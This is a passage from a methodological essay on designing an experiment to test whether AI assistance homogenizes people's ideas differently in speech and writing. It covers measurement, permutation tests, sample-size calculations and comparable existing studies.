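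Their labels were always true. False labels would allow a fuller test, in which half of the people who see human ideas believe an AI wrote them and half of those who see AI ideas believe a person did. The researchers would have to deceive participants and explain the deception afterwards.

Leaving out the labels doesn't give a neutral comparison, because people may still guess who wrote the ideas, often wrongly. *AI-human hybrid conversations* reports that 61% of people in discussions without any AI thought someone in the group was an AI, compared with 66% or 64%, depending on the AI's style, in discussions that included one. Researchers should therefore ask everyone at the end who they thought had written the ideas.

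### A later test without AI

In the last addition, everyone would return a day later and again after a month to work without help. They should get several new objects, in a different order for each person, rather than the single object used in Liu's month-later test.

Half of each group should also switch between speaking and writing. If people who wrote with AI are still more alike when they later speak without it, pasted text can't explain the similarity, and a habit of writing in a certain style probably can't either. If the similarity shows only when they write again, AI may have changed how they write more than it changed their ideas.

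People may drop out before the later test. In the 28-day trial, only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished. If more speakers than writers left, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable, despite random assignment. The researchers should report the dropout in each group and check whether those who left had given unusual answers in the first session.

### Making spoken and typed answers comparable

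People say roughly twice as much as they type, so comparing the embeddings of raw transcripts would partly measure length. Even at equal length, shared filler words could make transcripts look alike. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* cites evidence that word frequency distorts cosine similarity and that a few embedding dimensions can dominate it.

Researchers could avoid most of this by comparing lists of ideas. One team would reduce every idea, spoken or typed, to a short phrase such as "doorstop". A second team, which wouldn't know who had spoken or used AI, would group phrases that mean the same thing. The second team could also guess whether each list came from a speaker. If it guessed right much more than half the time, the first team had left clues in the lists.

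An LLM could shorten the ideas much more cheaply than people could, but people should check a sample of its work in case it uses the same stock phrase for different ideas.

Longer lists also overlap more by chance. If everyone picked ideas at random from the same pool of 20, two people with lists of five would share 25% of their ideas on average, and two people with lists of ten would share 50%. Researchers should therefore draw the same number of ideas at random from each list. Using everyone's first five ideas would also equalise the number, but it would measure only how similar people's early ideas are, and common ideas tend to come first.

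Researchers need to test the procedure on material for which the answer is known. They could take 100 finished lists and have people both speak and type each one. The ideas would be identical, so the procedure should find the same similarity among the spoken lists as among the typed ones. Any difference would be an error caused by the medium, and the researchers would know its size before they looked at the real results.

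### Shuffling people, not pairs

Neuroscientists also have to deal with related pairs when they study how similarly people's brains respond to a film. *Naturalistic FMRI* (Chen, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) describes shuffling people between two groups as the ideal way to compare them. *Comparing fMRI inter-subject correlations between groups* (Tohka, Pollick and colleagues) applies several permutation tests to matched groups that shouldn't have differed, and also recommends shuffling people, not individual similarity scores.

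To test whether AI had an effect among the people who wrote, a researcher would randomly shuffle the labels showing who used AI. *Conceptual Knowledge Shapes the Neural Representations of Learned Faces in Non-Visual Regions* used 10,000 such shuffles to compare two groups' brain responses. If 200 of 10,000 shuffles gave a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction, the p-value would be about 0.02.

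The interaction is harder to test this way. Shuffling all the labels among all four groups would test whether AI and writing have *any* effect, so a significant result might come from AI alone. It is simpler to calculate the interaction and find its margin of error with the jackknife described earlier, which leaves out one participant at a time.

These tests should treat two human partners as one unit, shuffling or leaving out both at once, because they influence each other's ideas. In a design like Ashkinaze's, where each person sees earlier participants' ideas, the same applies to the whole chain of 20 responses. A thousand people in pairs may therefore provide little more information than 500 people working alone.

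### How many people it would take

To plan the experiment, suppose each person gets one score, the average similarity of their ideas to everyone else's in their group. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that this requires the true effect to be 2.8 times its standard error.

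For a comparison of two groups with *n* people in each, the standard error is √(2/n) standard deviations. The number of people needed per group is therefore

n = 2 × 2.8² / d².

The formula gives about 141 for the average effect of 0.334 in de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis. An interaction compares two differences, so it has the uncertainty of four averages instead of two, and the 2 at the front of the formula becomes a 4.

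| Effect to detect | Size (d) | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in writing | 0.334 | 141 | 282 |
| Interaction, if AI has no effect in speech | 0.334 | 281 | 1,124 |
| Interaction, if AI has half its effect in speech | 0.167 | 1,126 | 4,504 |

The experiment in the last row needs 16 (4²) times as many people as the one in the first because, for the same total number of people, the standard error of the interaction is twice as large and the effect is half as large. The statistics blog Data Colada gives the same rule in terms of group size. An experiment needs twice as many people per group if the second factor removes the original effect completely, and four times as many if it removes 70%.

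A team that only added two speech groups of 141 to an existing typing experiment would have a 51% chance of detecting the larger interaction and about a 17% chance of detecting the smaller one. Such low power would not be unusual. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%.

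Such a small experiment can also exaggerate the interaction when it finds a significant one. In Gelman's example, with 10% power, the significant results overestimate the interaction more than threefold on average. Researchers also have to test the difference between AI's effects in writing and speech directly, because finding a significant effect only in writing wouldn't show that the two effects differ.

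The sample sizes of 281 and 1,126 are only rough guides, because people's scores aren't fully independent and the average of 0.334 combines studies that measured similarity in different ways. In the invented example, the interaction of 0.06 would be a third of a standard deviation if people's scores had a standard deviation of 0.18. If the standard deviation were 0.12, about 126 people per group would be enough. A pilot study could measure the standard deviation and provide data for simulating the full experiment.

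Having each person both speak and write would reduce the required sample size the most. Each participant would speak about one object and write about another, while AI use would still differ between people. If a person's two scores correlated at 0.5, detecting the larger interaction would take about 282 people in total instead of 1,124. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* found that such mixed designs raised power by 75% in simulations.

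Having the same person work both with and without AI would be riskier, because AI ideas from one task may still influence them in the next. In Ashkinaze's experiment, each participant worked on up to five objects, each under a different condition, so some may have carried ideas or strategies from the AI conditions into the control condition. That could have made the conditions look more similar than they were.

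### The closest existing studies

No published or preregistered study seems to have used all four groups and measured how alike people's ideas were. Modi Jain and Wang call for research that randomly assigns people to speak or type, but that alone would leave out the groups without AI. Several studies have used parts of the four-group design.

| Study | Speech or writing assigned at random? | Comparison without AI | Compared people's ideas? |
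|---|---|---|---|
| Modi Jain and Wang | No, students chose | None | No |
| Wuttke and colleagues | Yes, except for those allowed to choose | None | No |
| *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* | Yes | None | No |
| Ju and Aral | No, everyone typed | Human partners | Yes |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | No, everyone typed | Human-written examples | Yes |

The 28-day ChatGPT trial could provide data for the experiment's two AI groups. The researchers gave about a third of the participants practical topics from a shared list, such as how to save money and budget, and randomly assigned these people to text or voice. The trial's preregistered questions weren't about ideas, but with the participants' consent, someone could compare what different people said about the same topic. Some people in the voice groups typed, which would make the effect of text versus voice harder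 to measure.

### What a laboratory can't show

Even in a perfect version of this experiment, people would use a tool the researchers chose, probably for less than an hour. Someone who has talked to a voice assistant every day for two years may use it very differently from someone trying it for the first time.

The effect may also depend on whether people would have chosen the tool themselves. In a similar trial of ChatGPT, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants first said whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. According to the paper's full title, the support was better only when chosen but shifted preferences even when it was not. An experiment on ideas could likewise ask people whether they would rather speak or type, assign them to one at random regardless of their answer, and estimate the effect separately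 for each preference.

Field studies can follow people for longer. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* explains that researchers can't control whether people on the live platform use voice. But companies often release features in stages, and one could choose at random which schools or offices get a voice mode first. Researchers would compare those that have it with those still waiting, much as the petition study used Australia. A planned launch would avoid many of the problems with bans and outages, since it could last for months and researchers could measure people's work beforehand.

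If everyone already had a text chatbot, this would show only what happens when AI users start to speak. A second staggered launch could give dictation software without AI to people who don't use a chatbot, to show what happens when they start to speak. The difference between the two results would estimate the interaction, as long as the groups and tasks were similar.

Many people with access to a voice mode won't use it. If only one in five switched from typing to speaking, a change of 0.10 among those people would appear as an average change of 0.02 across everyone with access. Detecting an effect one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many people.

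The experiment should also give everyone the same question at intervals, some aloud and some in writing, and compare their unaided answers. It shouldn't use the chat logs to measure the outcome, because people bring different problems to a chatbot and say more when they speak.

Ordinary experiments can also miss AI's influence on people who don't use it. If students with a chatbot spread its ideas in class, students without one will sound similar too, and the difference between the two groups will shrink. To measure this, researchers could give access to nobody in some schools, half the students in others and everyone in the rest. They could then compare students without access in the half-access schools with students in schools where nobody had it. This would require many schools, because students in the same school influence one another, so a school of 500 students provides far less information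 than 500 unconnected people.
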